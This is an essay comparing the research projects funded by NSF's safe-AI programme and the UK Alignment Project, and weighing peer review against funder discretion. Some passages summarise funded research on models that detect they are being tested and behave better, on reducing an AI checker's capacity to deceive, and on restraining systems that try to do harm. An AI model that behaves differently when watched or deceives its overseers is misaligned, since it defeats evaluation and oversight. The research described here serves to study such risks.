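NSF announced 11 projects at once, two more than it had planned for each deadline. It described each in a sentence or two and gave the total funding, $10.9 million, but not the individual amounts. The announcement seems to date from late June 2024, when *NSF Selects Research Projects to Develop Secure AI Technologies* (Cooper, 2024) reported it. Some recipients knew months earlier. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) says that the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory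 at the University of Pennsylvania, publicised two of the grants in December 2023. Second-round proposals were due in January 2024, so applicants could not use NSF's announcement to see what had won.

NSF made further awards in 2024, according to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting of the programme's researchers in Philadelphia. Two projects outside the original 11 probably belong to this second round. One, on testing autonomous vehicles, appears in a list of posters on CPS-VO, a website for researchers of computer-controlled physical systems. The other is the subject of CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*.

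The comparison below uses ten projects from the Alignment Project. AISI described three when it announced its first 60 grants, and the recipients or CIFAR, the Canadian backer, described the other seven. These ten are not a representative sample. Three involve Stanford University, five are Canadian and none is British, although a fund led by the British government presumably supported some British teams. They show what kinds of project the programme funded, but not how common each kind was.

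### Sorting the projects

The classification follows three rules:

- The system studied is the technology that the team wants to understand or make safe. Robots, vehicles and power grids count as physical systems. Work on learning algorithms with no particular use counts as machine learning in general, and work on abstract decision-makers counts as none.
- Theory from a discipline outside computing, engineering and statistics determines the method even if the team also plans proofs or experiments. Otherwise, a project counts as mathematical if it aims at a proof, a statistical guarantee or a formal model, and as building and testing if it does not.
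- The recipient is the organisation that leads the work. A research institute attached to a university counts as a university.

| | NSF (13 projects) | Alignment Project (10 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| **System studied** | | |
| Robots and other physical systems | 6 | 0 |
| Machine learning in general | 5 | 5 |
| Large language models | 2 | 3 |
| None | 0 | 2 |
| **Method** | | |
| Proof, statistical guarantee or formal model | 6 | 3 |
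| Building and testing | 5 | 2 |
| Theory from another discipline | 0 | 4 |
| Unclear | 2 | 1 |
| **Recipient** | | |
| University | 12 | 8 |
| Other non-profit or research institute | 0 | 2 |
| Company | 0 | 0 |
| Unclear | 1 | 0 |

All 23 projects could be classified by system, but ten were doubtful in at least one respect. Two NSF projects from the GRASP Lab count as machine learning in general because NSF's summaries do not name a machine, but they are probably about robots, since GRASP is a robotics laboratory. The second-round project on model-based and model-free learning could also be about physical systems. A project on "AI-based sequential generation" counts as language-model research, though NSF did not use that term. A Wisconsin project on detecting unfamiliar data is also doubtful because it might include guarantees as well as tests.

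Three of the Alignment Project's ten projects are not counted as language-model research but could easily be, including a study of how to correct AI systems after release. Two of the three also combine theory from another discipline with proofs or experiments. A mathematical model of misalignment might not lead to a proof, and the description of a project on human preferences is too short to show what method it uses.

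The main contrast would remain even if every doubtful case were reclassified. NSF would have up to nine projects on physical systems, and the Alignment Project would still have none. NSF would still have no more than two projects on language models, while the Alignment Project would have up to six of ten.

Across NSF's awards as a whole, most investigators "have their roots in control theory, cyber-physical systems, or formal methods", according to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*. Cyber-physical systems are machines that software controls, and formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that software meets a specification. The second-round awards missing from the table are therefore unlikely to reverse the pattern.

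### NSF's projects

Control engineers often begin by listing a machine's possible states, such as its position and speed, and marking some of them as safe. They then try to prove that a machine that starts in a safe state will always stay in one. The workshop report gives the example of proving that a quadrotor, a small drone with four propellers, will not hit the ceiling. Learned components make such proofs harder, because nobody can list what a vision network will output for every possible image.

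"Guaranteed Tubes for Safe Learning across Autonomy Architectures", a project at the University of Illinois and the University of South Carolina, is named after one way of getting such a proof. Suppose a controller guarantees that no part of a drone will stray more than 20 centimetres from its planned path in any wind the team has allowed for. The drone's possible positions then form a tube around the path, and the drone can't hit an obstacle that lies outside the tube. If the drone learns more about the wind, the tube can shrink, letting it fly safely through narrower gaps.

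The team plans to build a system called "Data-enabled Simplex". In the original Simplex design, an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified runs the machine most of the time, and a simple, verified controller takes over when the machine nears the edge of its set of safe states. The new version is meant to let machines learn about unexpected changes and unknown obstacles. Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, says possible uses include transport, space exploration, health care and power infrastructure.

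One of the two Pennsylvania projects works with probabilities. The word "conformal" in its title refers to a statistical method for putting limits on a model's errors. Suppose a warehouse robot's vision system estimates the distance to the nearest person. The team measures the error in 99 test cases, ranks the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, say 12 centimetres. In a new case, the error will be at most 12 centimetres with a probability of at least 90%, so the robot can add that much to its safety margin. In general, with *n* test cases and a tolerated failure rate of α, the team takes the error whose rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

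This method does not require knowing how the vision network works, which makes it attractive for learned components. It assumes that the new case comes from the same conditions as the test cases, so the guarantee no longer holds if the warehouse changes its lighting. The other Pennsylvania project, with the University of California, Berkeley, studies the closely related problem of machines in unknown environments that have to take some risks to collect the data that would make them safer.

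The CRASH project at the University of Virginia will search for rare but realistic traffic situations in which existing self-driving software fails, then improve the software so that it does not fail in the same way again. It does not try to prove that the software has no failures. The project's title calls these situations "adversarial", which is compatible with NSF's exclusion of research on adversaries because the adversary here is a tool for finding plausible accidents, not a person attacking the car.

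Testing of this kind can find real faults in real software, but it can't show that it has found all of them. Proofs can rule out whole classes of failure, but *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification scales badly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. For example, "the car recognises pedestrians" is harder to write as a formula than "the car never exceeds the speed limit". A project at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta University tries to complement yes-or-no answers about autonomous systems with quantitative assessments, according to Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*.

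The remaining projects on physical systems cover a monitor that intervenes when self-driving cars or home robots are about to do something unsafe (Princeton University), and learning systems for power grids (Virginia Tech and Berkeley). George Mason University's second-round project will test, debug and repair the separate software modules of autonomous vehicles in near-collisions. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, usually lacks safety guarantees. Another first-round project, at the University of Michigan, Arizona State University and Ohio State University, aims to provide them.

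Only two of the 13 concern the kind of AI that people now use every day. In "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term", Harvard University researchers want mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. A chatbot has no physical limit to stay within, such as a ceiling, so the team must first decide what counts as straying, which depends heavily on who is asking and why.

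The other project, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, concerns systems that generate their output one piece at a time, as language models do with text. Some limits on this output, such as a ban on printing a patient's name, are easy to check at every step. But NSF also wrote that the work would align AI systems with human values and prevent discrimination, and there is no agreed formula for either. The team may find a way to enforce the checkable limits without achieving these broader goals.

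### Three projects that AISI chose to describe

The UK AI Security Institute described three grants in its announcement to show the range of the programme. The first went to LawZero, a Canadian non-profit founded by one of the programme's advisers, for Scientist AI. LawZero wants this system to give trustworthy answers without having goals of its own.

Language models learn from huge amounts of web text in which facts, opinions and lies look much the same. LawZero's system will track where each piece of text came from and how reliable it is. It might treat a forum post saying that a herb cures cancer only as evidence that somebody made the claim. This approach should also reduce the risk that the system reproduces bad habits from human writing.

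In the second part, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language, so people can read the exchange. LawZero will also train the checker to minimise its agency (its tendency to pursue goals), so that it is less likely to deceive anyone. The exchange will help human supervisors only if the components rely on what they write to each other. Otherwise, people could read a convincing argument that had little to do with the answer.

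Dirk Bergemann of Yale University, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues will apply mechanism design and information design to AI. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules under which self-interested people produce a good result. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If a buyer who values a painting at £100 bids £120, she might have to pay £110, and if she bids £80, she might lose it to someone who bid £90. She does best by bidding exactly what the painting is worth to her, so bidders have a reason to reveal their true valuations and nobody has to trust them to be honest.

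Information design involves a similar question about what each participant should know. The researchers are especially interested in memory, because developers can make an AI system forget. For example, a human buyer can't judge an inventor's secret recipe without reading it, and would still know it if the deal failed. An AI system could read the recipe, report what it is worth and then erase it from memory. The researchers also plan to model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time.

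Economists usually assume that a participant has fairly stable preferences and chooses sensibly among its options. AI systems may not fit this assumption, and the project's value depends partly on whether they do. A rule that works on a consistent bargainer could fail on a system that behaves differently when someone rewords the question. But economists already know how to design rules for participants whose goals they can't observe, and people who supervise advanced AI face a similar problem.

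Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, both at Stanford, want to make the results of training more predictable. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to reduce its errors. Several different models can do equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. With today's methods, it is hard to predict which of these models training will produce.

Their method, Energy Conserving Descent, treats training more like a ball moving without friction. Physicists can often calculate how likely such a ball is to be in each part of a landscape, and the method likewise has a known probability distribution. If there were an 80% chance of being in one valley and a 20% chance of being in another, researchers could try to change the landscape to make the valley they preferred more likely. The team will test the method at a meaningful scale and examine whether it can steer training towards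 complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones.

This could fall short in at least two ways. The distribution describes where the ball tends to be after a long time, and a real training run may stop too early for the calculation to apply. Also, even if researchers knew the odds of each valley, they would need a separate way to recognise which valleys contain aligned models.

### The other seven

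*MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford's department of management science and engineering, describes two more grants involving the university. Ben Van Roy will develop a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system "that poses catastrophic risk". He is also working with Ramesh Johari on a project, led by the statistician John Duchi, about what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

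The ELLIS Institute (2026), in Tübingen, Germany, will study test awareness, a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, its results may be weak evidence of how it will behave in normal use. The institute plans to publish benchmarks, datasets and other tools for researchers.

Brooks describes the four Canadian projects:

- Zhijing Jin, at the University of Toronto, will use game theory to seek provable safety guarantees for groups of AI agents that work together.
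- Linglong Kong, at the University of Alberta, will study whether further training can reliably correct a system that has developed unwanted behaviour after release.
- Yonatan Kahn, also at Toronto, will use simulated data from particle physics to study how AI systems learn.
- Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, will estimate how often language models fail when failures are extremely rare.

Kahn's project uses simulated physics data because researchers choose the process that produces it and can compare that process with what the model learned. With ordinary text or photographs, they don't know exactly what process produced the data, so they can't easily tell whether a model has discovered it. The project's connection to misaligned AI is less direct than that of the other nine.

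Jiang's problem is that ordinary testing reveals very little about rare failures. If a model passes *n* independent tests, the tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a model with that failure rate would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Statisticians in other fields need fewer tests because they sample more of the dangerous cases and correct for it afterwards. To make that correction, they must know by how much they oversampled those cases, which may be difficult with language models.

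Jiang's grant and NSF's CRASH grant both concern failures that ordinary tests miss, though Jiang studies language models, including jailbreaks, and the Virginia team studies cars. Some of the two programmes' scientific questions are therefore more alike than the counts in the table suggest.

Three of the ten projects deal with AISI's control challenge, which is to restrain systems that try to do harm. They are the economists', the ELLIS Institute's and Jin's, and each also covers other topics.

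### Recipients and amounts

NSF's 11 first-round projects involved 15 institutions in 13 states. Six were collaborations between universities. Pennsylvania, Berkeley and Illinois each took part in two projects. Grants also went beyond the best-known computer science departments, to institutions in Nebraska, South Carolina and Augusta, Georgia.

The ten Alignment Project grants went to Canada (five), the United States (four) and Germany (one), only three of the eight countries that received grants. LawZero is Canadian but is not among CIFAR's four, so its money probably came from another member of the coalition. It is unclear whether CIFAR's four are part of the 60 or additional to them. The UK AI Security Institute now says that the first round supported "over 60 projects", which is consistent with both possibilities.

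None of the ten grants went to a company, but ten projects are too few to show whether any company succeeded.

NSF's 11 first-round grants totalled $10.9 million, an average of about $991,000. Grants for smaller "Foundation" projects were limited to $800,000, so at least three of the 11 must have been larger "Synergy" grants. According to Mallon, one of the two Pennsylvania projects was a Synergy project and the other was a Foundation project.

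The Alignment Project's grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged £450,000. That average is about $600,000 at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift, or three-fifths of NSF's average. But NSF's projects generally last longer, so annual budgets in the two programmes may have been fairly similar. NSF's average grant comes to about $330,000 a year if spread over three years. The Alignment Project's comes to about $300,000 a year over two years, or $600,000 if spent in one.

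Of the ten grants, only the four Canadian ones have published amounts. Each is worth $165,000 (presumably Canadian) for the first year, which makes $660,000 in total. If CIFAR keeps to its total of $1 million, it could pay for a second year of only two of the four projects.

The ELLIS Institute's grant pays five researchers to work full time for two years. If the grant is within the programme's usual maximum of £1 million, it provides at most £100,000 per researcher per year. The institute names the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which AISI is part of, as the funder. Two years is far longer than AISI had recommended for projects it funded directly, so AISI was evidently willing to make exceptions.

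### How the projects match the calls

NSF got much of what it asked for. Its call stressed rare events, unfamiliar conditions and monitoring for unsafe behaviour, and at least seven of the 11 first-round summaries mention one of these. Some applicants followed the call very closely. In the abstract of the project on model-based and model-free learning, the researchers write that learning-enabled systems have been "rapidly increasing in size, acquiring new capabilities", which is almost identical to the opening of NSF's programme description. The researchers also repeat NSF's point about fixed test sets.

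The topics in NSF's call that were closest to Open Philanthropy's interests are harder to find in the awards. None of the 11 summaries mentions reverse-engineering a model to see how it works, or a system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal. The summaries for the Harvard project and the joint UCLA and Illinois project come close to the second topic when they refer to intended behaviour and human values. The summaries are very short, so some projects may include such work, but NSF did not emphasise it when it introduced them.

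The awards also covered a narrower range of systems than the call. NSF had mentioned medical tools, criminal justice and finance, but none of the 11 award summaries focuses on any of these.

The organisers of the Philadelphia workshop seem to have noticed how narrow the group of grant holders was. They wanted "additional perspectives" and also invited researchers in machine-learning theory and natural language processing. One of the four working groups discussed attacks on AI systems and defences against them, which NSF had excluded from the call. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* describes the safety of robots and other autonomous systems as the catalyst for the programme. That is a narrower account of its purpose than the call gives, but it fits the awards well.

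The Alignment Project's awards are harder to compare with its call, because UK AISI accepted almost any project on its two broad challenges. The ten projects reflect the programme's interest in other disciplines and in areas that UK AISI considered underrated. Few alignment researchers work on auction theory or particle physics. The ELLIS Institute's subject is less neglected, since AI companies and safety researchers already worry about models that recognise when they are being tested. The institute linked its proposal to six of UK AISI's priority areas.

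None of the ten uses cognitive science as its main method or is a proof about debate between AI systems, though both are important parts of the research agenda. AISI says the full set of 60 includes work in cognitive science. LawZero's pair of components, one that proposes and one that checks, is broadly related to debate.

The difference between the two programmes is clearest in Van Roy's subject. He asks how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system, while NSF's researchers mostly ask how to keep a machine with a known task from failing. Both are safety research under the terms of the call that funded them.

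### Results so far

Many of the grants are still running, so published results show only a small part of what either programme has achieved. The George Mason project runs from October 2024 to September 2027, according to CPS-VO. The ELLIS Institute announced its two-year grant in February 2026. The initial announcements describe plans, so they can't show whether any project worked.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, which appeared in September 2026, acknowledges the Alignment Project. It concerns an extra stage of training, between a language model's general training and its final fine-tuning, that developers use to encourage good behaviour. The acknowledgement does not give the grant's title, so the paper may come from one of the ten projects or from another.

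Its researchers also had a grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is not on AISI's list of backers. Coefficient Giving, which observed NSF's review, has therefore also helped pay for research under the Alignment Project, through its own grant.

NSF-funded researchers presented results in talks and posters at the Philadelphia workshop in February 2025, when most first-round projects were probably little more than a year old. The workshop report sets out a research agenda but does not assess individual projects. The 2023 and 2024 announcements predate NSF's wave of grant cancellations, so they do not show whether all 11 projects continued.

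Some of this research would probably have fitted an existing NSF programme. The poster list that includes the George Mason project has 133 entries, most of them from NSF's much older programme on cyber-physical systems. One of those is a Northeastern University project called "Safe Learning-Enabled Cyberphysical Systems", which, judging by its award number, dates from about 2020. NSF was already paying for work on this subject, under almost the same name, before Open Philanthropy contributed any money.

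## Whether the review system explains the difference

The two sets of awards may differ because NSF used peer review, which favours established academic topics. If so, funders choosing for themselves would have picked different topics, as in the Alignment Project, where AISI's own experts probably made most of the rejections.

Some of this argument is doubtful even without the research on peer review. Control theory is an established field, but so are auction theory, statistics and particle physics, and the Alignment Project drew on all of them. AISI also backed established researchers, funding prominent economists and Bengio's LawZero. Its projects were unusual mainly because they applied old disciplines to misaligned AI. The narrower claim that NSF's reviewers preferred problems their own fields already recognised is more plausible.

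The two programmes are also impure examples. NSF's staff could overrule their reviewers, and AISI had a panel of experts at its second stage.

### Reviewers and unusual ideas

The best recent evidence that reviewers penalise unusual work comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied renewal decisions for more than 100,000 NIH grants. They measured risk in four ways, including how far researchers had moved from their earlier work and how much they stood out from others in their field. On all four measures, riskier grants were markedly less likely to be renewed, and the gap was larger for new investigators.

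Reviewers of NIH renewals, though, could see the results of the earlier grant, while NSF's reviewers in 2023 had only a plan to judge. Azoulay (2023) proposed using NIH's records of applications to find out whether the penalty also exists for first applications. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they have access only to the proposals that NIH funded, as Stephan and Franzoni (2023) point out. A proposal's subject also doesn't determine its risk, since a control engineer can propose a proof that will probably fail and an alignment researcher can propose a benchmark that will almost certainly work.

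Agencies can make conservative choices even if no reviewer dislikes new ideas. One possible reason, according to *Choose Your Moments*, is that agencies typically average reviewers' scores, and novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ones. Suppose three reviewers give a robot project 4, 4 and 4 out of 5, and give a study of deceptive language models 5, 5 and 1. The robot project has the higher average, 4 to 3.7, although two of the three reviewers preferred the other. An NSF programme officer doesn't have to follow the average, so averaging could have shaped the AI safety awards only if the officers stayed close to it.

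Researchers also disagree about whether reviewers' scores predict good results. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) summarise the dispute in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*. One analysis covered 137,215 grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. Among grants that the same committee had judged in the same year, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after allowing for the applicant's past record. But *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, which used the same data, found that scores predicted performance only among the best-rated grants.

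Neither result is much evidence of how well reviewers choose between subjects. The first analysis compares grants reviewed by the same committee, so a committee of engineers could undervalue every alignment proposal and still rank the rest well. Citations are also a poor measure of work on a neglected problem, because few researchers are working on it and could cite the results.

### Disagreement and bias

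Another criticism of peer review is that reviewers can't agree. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 experienced reviewers score 25 real proposals, all of which NIH had funded, some only after revision. According to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), scores for the same proposal differed as much as scores for different proposals.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, report that Pier's estimate of reliability was exactly zero. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the proposals rather than from other causes, such as who read them. They object that all 25 proposals were good enough to fund. Removing the weak proposals, which are the easiest to recognise, makes reviewers seem to disagree more. When they used scores for the full range of submissions, including 2,076 applications to NIH, they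 found reliability above 0.6.

The two findings are compatible. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether poorer applications deserved funding but only 33–35% of the time for the top-scoring ones, and greater expertise did not improve agreement.

The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), falls between the extremes. It analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. It also cites an early study of NSF in which a single reviewer's score had a reliability between 0.17 and 0.37. If one reviewer's reliability is *r*, the average of *n* reviewers' scores has a reliability of *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The NSF figures therefore rise to between 0.45 and 0.70 with four reviewers, and to between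 0.67 and 0.85 with ten, the most that NSF usually asked.

Luck therefore probably affected which strong proposals NSF funded. But reviewers who disagree at random will, on average, fund each subject in proportion to the number of good proposals about it, so only a shared preference could lead them to favor one subject over another, such as robots over chatbots.

Such a preference is hard to detect from the awards alone. Two of NSF's 11 first-round projects concerned language models. If half of the fundable proposals had been about language models, a random draw of 11 would include two or fewer only about 3% of the time, and the awards would be fairly good evidence of bias. If a quarter had been, this would happen about 46% of the time, and the awards would not suggest bias. NSF did not give a breakdown of proposals by subject when it announced the awards.

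### Staff with a free hand

ARPA-E, a US agency that funds risky energy technology, provides the closest thing to a test of the two systems on the same proposals. Its programme directors choose projects, subject to the agency head's approval, but it also gets outside reviews of every full proposal. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) notes that the law gives the directors this discretion, "as opposed to strict reviewer scoring".

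Goldstein and Kearney used ARPA-E's records of 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 to see how often the directors departed from the reviewers' ranking. They counted a funded project as "promoted" if its average score was too low for it to have won on score alone. In a battery programme that funded nine of 74 proposals, for example, this meant a score below the ninth highest. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted. If the directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been closer to 69%.

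Among proposals with the same average score, the directors tended to choose those on which reviewers disagreed. They also preferred proposals that had at least one enthusiastic reviewer or that reviewers had called "creative". They would therefore often have picked the study with scores of 5, 5 and 1.

Promoted projects did about as well as the others on publications, patent applications and commercial progress, with some exceptions. For example, projects promoted despite one very low score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. The comparison leaves out the highly rated proposals that the directors rejected, because nobody knows what those would have produced. A few years is also too short to judge technology meant to transform the energy system.

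If NSF's officers had overruled reviewers as often as ARPA-E's directors did, about six of the 11 first-round awards would have gone to proposals that a strict ranking would have rejected. The subjects of the awards might not have changed, though. An ARPA-E director defines a technical problem first and then chooses among proposals to solve it, so a director who chooses an unusual battery proposal over a better-rated one is still funding battery research.

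NSF's officers probably used their freedom more sparingly. The Good Science Project quotes a 2014 report in *Science* that NSF was spending only a fifth of what some senior officials thought it should on EAGER grants, which need no outside review. The report also said that many officers seemed uncomfortable without outside reviewers. This is indirect evidence, but officers who dislike deciding without reviewers may well dislike overruling them too. It supports one premise of the tempting argument, that reviewers' opinions had real influence at NSF.

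### Applying each call's rules to the other's projects

The review system explains less of the difference if the rules had already separated the two sets of projects. Suppose the teams behind the ten known Alignment Project grants had submitted the same ideas to NSF in 2023. NSF would have turned away six because their lead institutions were in Canada or Germany. Of the four American teams, the economists designing rules for AI systems and Van Roy's team, which proposed a mathematical model of misalignment, would have had little to write under NSF's compulsory "Validation" heading. The physicists' training method could have met the requirement, and perhaps the project on people's preferences could have too. NSF's reviewers would then have seen about two of the ten.

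The teams might have written different proposals for a different call, so this exercise exaggerates how much the rules excluded. Still, even if NSF had let a specialist at Open Philanthropy make every decision, it would have funded few projects like AISI's under the same rules.

The exercise is less conclusive in the other direction. AISI's eligibility rules would have admitted all the universities that won NSF grants, but its experts would have had to decide whether a drone that avoids obstacles is relevant to misaligned AI. They would probably have rejected most of the robot projects. Relevance was one of AISI's assessment criteria, so it's impossible to say whether scope or review would have been responsible for those rejections.

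Scope doesn't fully explain NSF's awards. NSF had asked for work on interpretability and unintended goals, but neither was prominent among the winners. Reviewers may have disliked these topics, but a prejudice against alignment research can't explain why medicine, finance and criminal justice were missing too.

A more likely reason is that NSF drew its usual applicants. It had been funding work on the safety of computer-controlled machines for years, so researchers in that field watched for its calls and knew how to write proposals for them. Interpretability researchers had less reason to look, and some of the most prominent, such as Olah, worked at companies that couldn't apply. NSF's officers may also have recruited many of their reviewers from the same engineering community. If so, it would be hard to separate the reviewers' effect from the applicants'.

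### Grant length and timing

Grant length should, if anything, have made the Alignment Project more cautious than NSF. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research organisation, with 393 winners of early-career prizes who relied largely on NIH grants. HHMI usually appointed people for five years, let them change direction and was lenient at the first review. NIH funded defined projects, typically for three to five years, and was less forgiving of failure.

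After adjusting for differences between the groups, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that HHMI's support increased the number of papers scientists published by 39% and the number that ranked in the top 1% for citations by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work. More generous budgets may account for some of this, and the scientists were not assigned to HHMI support at random.

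Expert juries chose both groups in this study, although people sometimes cite it as evidence against peer review. It is mainly about what scientists do with different kinds of money. In 1980 NIH's reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop the boldest of the three projects in his proposal. They misjudged the idea, but NIH funded him anyway, and the grant left him enough freedom to put almost all his effort into that project. In 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the resulting technique.

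If the HHMI result applies to AI safety, NSF's longer grants gave researchers more room to take risks than AISI's did. Grant length could also have affected the subjects, because a team can run an experiment on an existing language model in weeks, while building and testing a robot often takes years.

Timing probably explains more of the difference than the review system does. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months before NSF published its call and about six months before the first deadline. Many academics would have had preliminary results on vehicles or robots by then, but not on chatbots. By the time AISI opened its call in July 2025, language models were the obvious subject for AI safety research.

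If timing were the main cause, NSF's second round, whose deadline was January 2024, should have included more work on language models. The two projects that probably come from that round are not about language models, but two projects are too few to draw a conclusion from.

### What Open Philanthropy chose alone

Open Philanthropy's own calls are the best guide to what it would have funded without NSF. Its 2025 request for proposals covered 21 research areas, including the work on jailbreaks that NSF's call largely ruled out, and applicants first submitted 300 words instead of NSF's 15 pages. The roughly $40 million request was also a large expansion. According to Transformer, a publication that Open Philanthropy funds, the philanthropy had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, little more than NSF awarded in its first round.

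A funder with these priorities would almost certainly not have produced NSF's list of awards, but the difference starts with the request. Even if Open Philanthropy had sent the 2025 proposals to outside reviewers and followed their ranking exactly, the winners would still have been working on the subjects it had asked for. The 2025 request is therefore better evidence about scope than about how to choose among proposals.

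It also came two years after NSF's call, so a direct comparison can't separate the effect of the funder from the effect of progress in AI. Open Philanthropy had already requested work on interpretability and unintended goals in 2021, before ChatGPT, so a funder could support these topics before chatbots became popular. Most academics, however, may not have had anything to propose until later.

Funders with discretion don't always favour language models over proofs and machines, either. Open Philanthropy chose to give $5 million to NSF's programme, perhaps because NSF could reach engineers whom Open Philanthropy's own staff would not have found. ARIA, a British agency modelled on the US defence research agency DARPA, is also part of the Alignment Project's coalition. Its Safeguarded AI programme seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave, which is close to what NSF asked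 for. Transformer reported that the programme had £59 million, almost four times the Alignment Project's initial fund.

The evidence suggests that scope and eligibility explain most of the contrast between the two programmes, followed by timing and the pool of applicants. The review system may have influenced which projects won within each programme, but it is a weak explanation for why one programme funded drones and the other economists.

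### The case for each system

The choice of review system still matters to applicants and funders, even if it didn't cause this particular difference.

Merit review is more open because several outsiders read a proposal against published criteria, and a rejected applicant learns what they thought. Goldstein and Kearney say supporters also value its resistance to corruption and political influence. This is particularly useful in a co-funded call, where staff may want to please a partner.

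Critics reply that reviewers have friends and rivals too, especially in a field as small as AI safety, and that anonymity hides these relationships. If experts rarely agree on which proposals are best, the reasons given to a rejected applicant may also reflect only one reviewer's taste. Pier's team suggested using reviewers only to remove the weak proposals and then drawing lots among the rest. A lottery leaves no room for favouritism, but it could fund four projects on the same problem and none on another.

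Discretion is faster. AISI promised its first decisions within a week of the deadline, while NSF aimed for six months, long enough for developers to replace the language model a team planned to study. Discretion also lets someone back an idea that most reviewers would reject. NIH's records offer slight evidence that this can work well when staff do it rarely. About 1% of the 137,215 grants had such poor scores that NIH must have funded them out of order, and these later drew more citations than expected from their scores.

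The ARPA-E study supports letting staff overrule reviews they have read, but it offers much less support for deciding without any reviews. ARPA-E has outside experts read even the short concept papers, lets applicants respond to reviews of their full proposals, and hires directors for three-year terms. There is no sign that AISI's sponsors had any outside reviews to consult when they rejected most applicants. One person's blind spots can also shape a whole programme, and some of the ARPA-E staff whom Goldstein and Kearney interviewed had quite different attitudes to risk.

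### Records that would settle it

Both agencies presumably have records that could distinguish between these explanations. The most useful would be each proposal's subject, its scores and, if it was rejected, the reason.

| Possible cause | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| NSF's reviewers | Many proposals on language models, with lower scores than robot proposals from similarly experienced teams |
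| NSF's programme officers | Proposals on language models that scored well but lost to lower-rated ones on other subjects |
| NSF's scope | Many proposals on alignment that NSF returned without review, or researchers who say the headings put them off |
| The applicants | Few proposals on language models, but with the same success rate as the rest |
| Timing | A clear rise in proposals on language models between May 2023 and January 2024 |
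| AISI's sponsors | Rejected expressions of interest on robots or vehicles that outside experts rate highly |

More than one of these could be true. Neither agency would have a record of researchers who chose not to apply, so measuring the effect of scope would also require a survey.

Confidentiality is an obstacle, but other agencies have found ways to share data despite it. Erosheva and colleagues worked with published NIH scores that included unsuccessful applications. Goldstein and Kearney assembled their data at ARPA-E's offices and removed identifying details before taking it away. NSF could allow something similar for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, although the programme is so small that a proposal's subject alone might reveal who had applied.

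AISI could test this more directly by drawing 100 expressions of interest at random, removing the names and asking outside experts to score them by the original criteria. Each is 1,200 words long, so ten reviewers could cover all 100 by reading ten each, and a second or third reading would show how much they agreed. If their favourites covered much the same subjects as AISI's shortlist, that would be evidence against the idea that the sponsors' own tastes determined what the programme funded.
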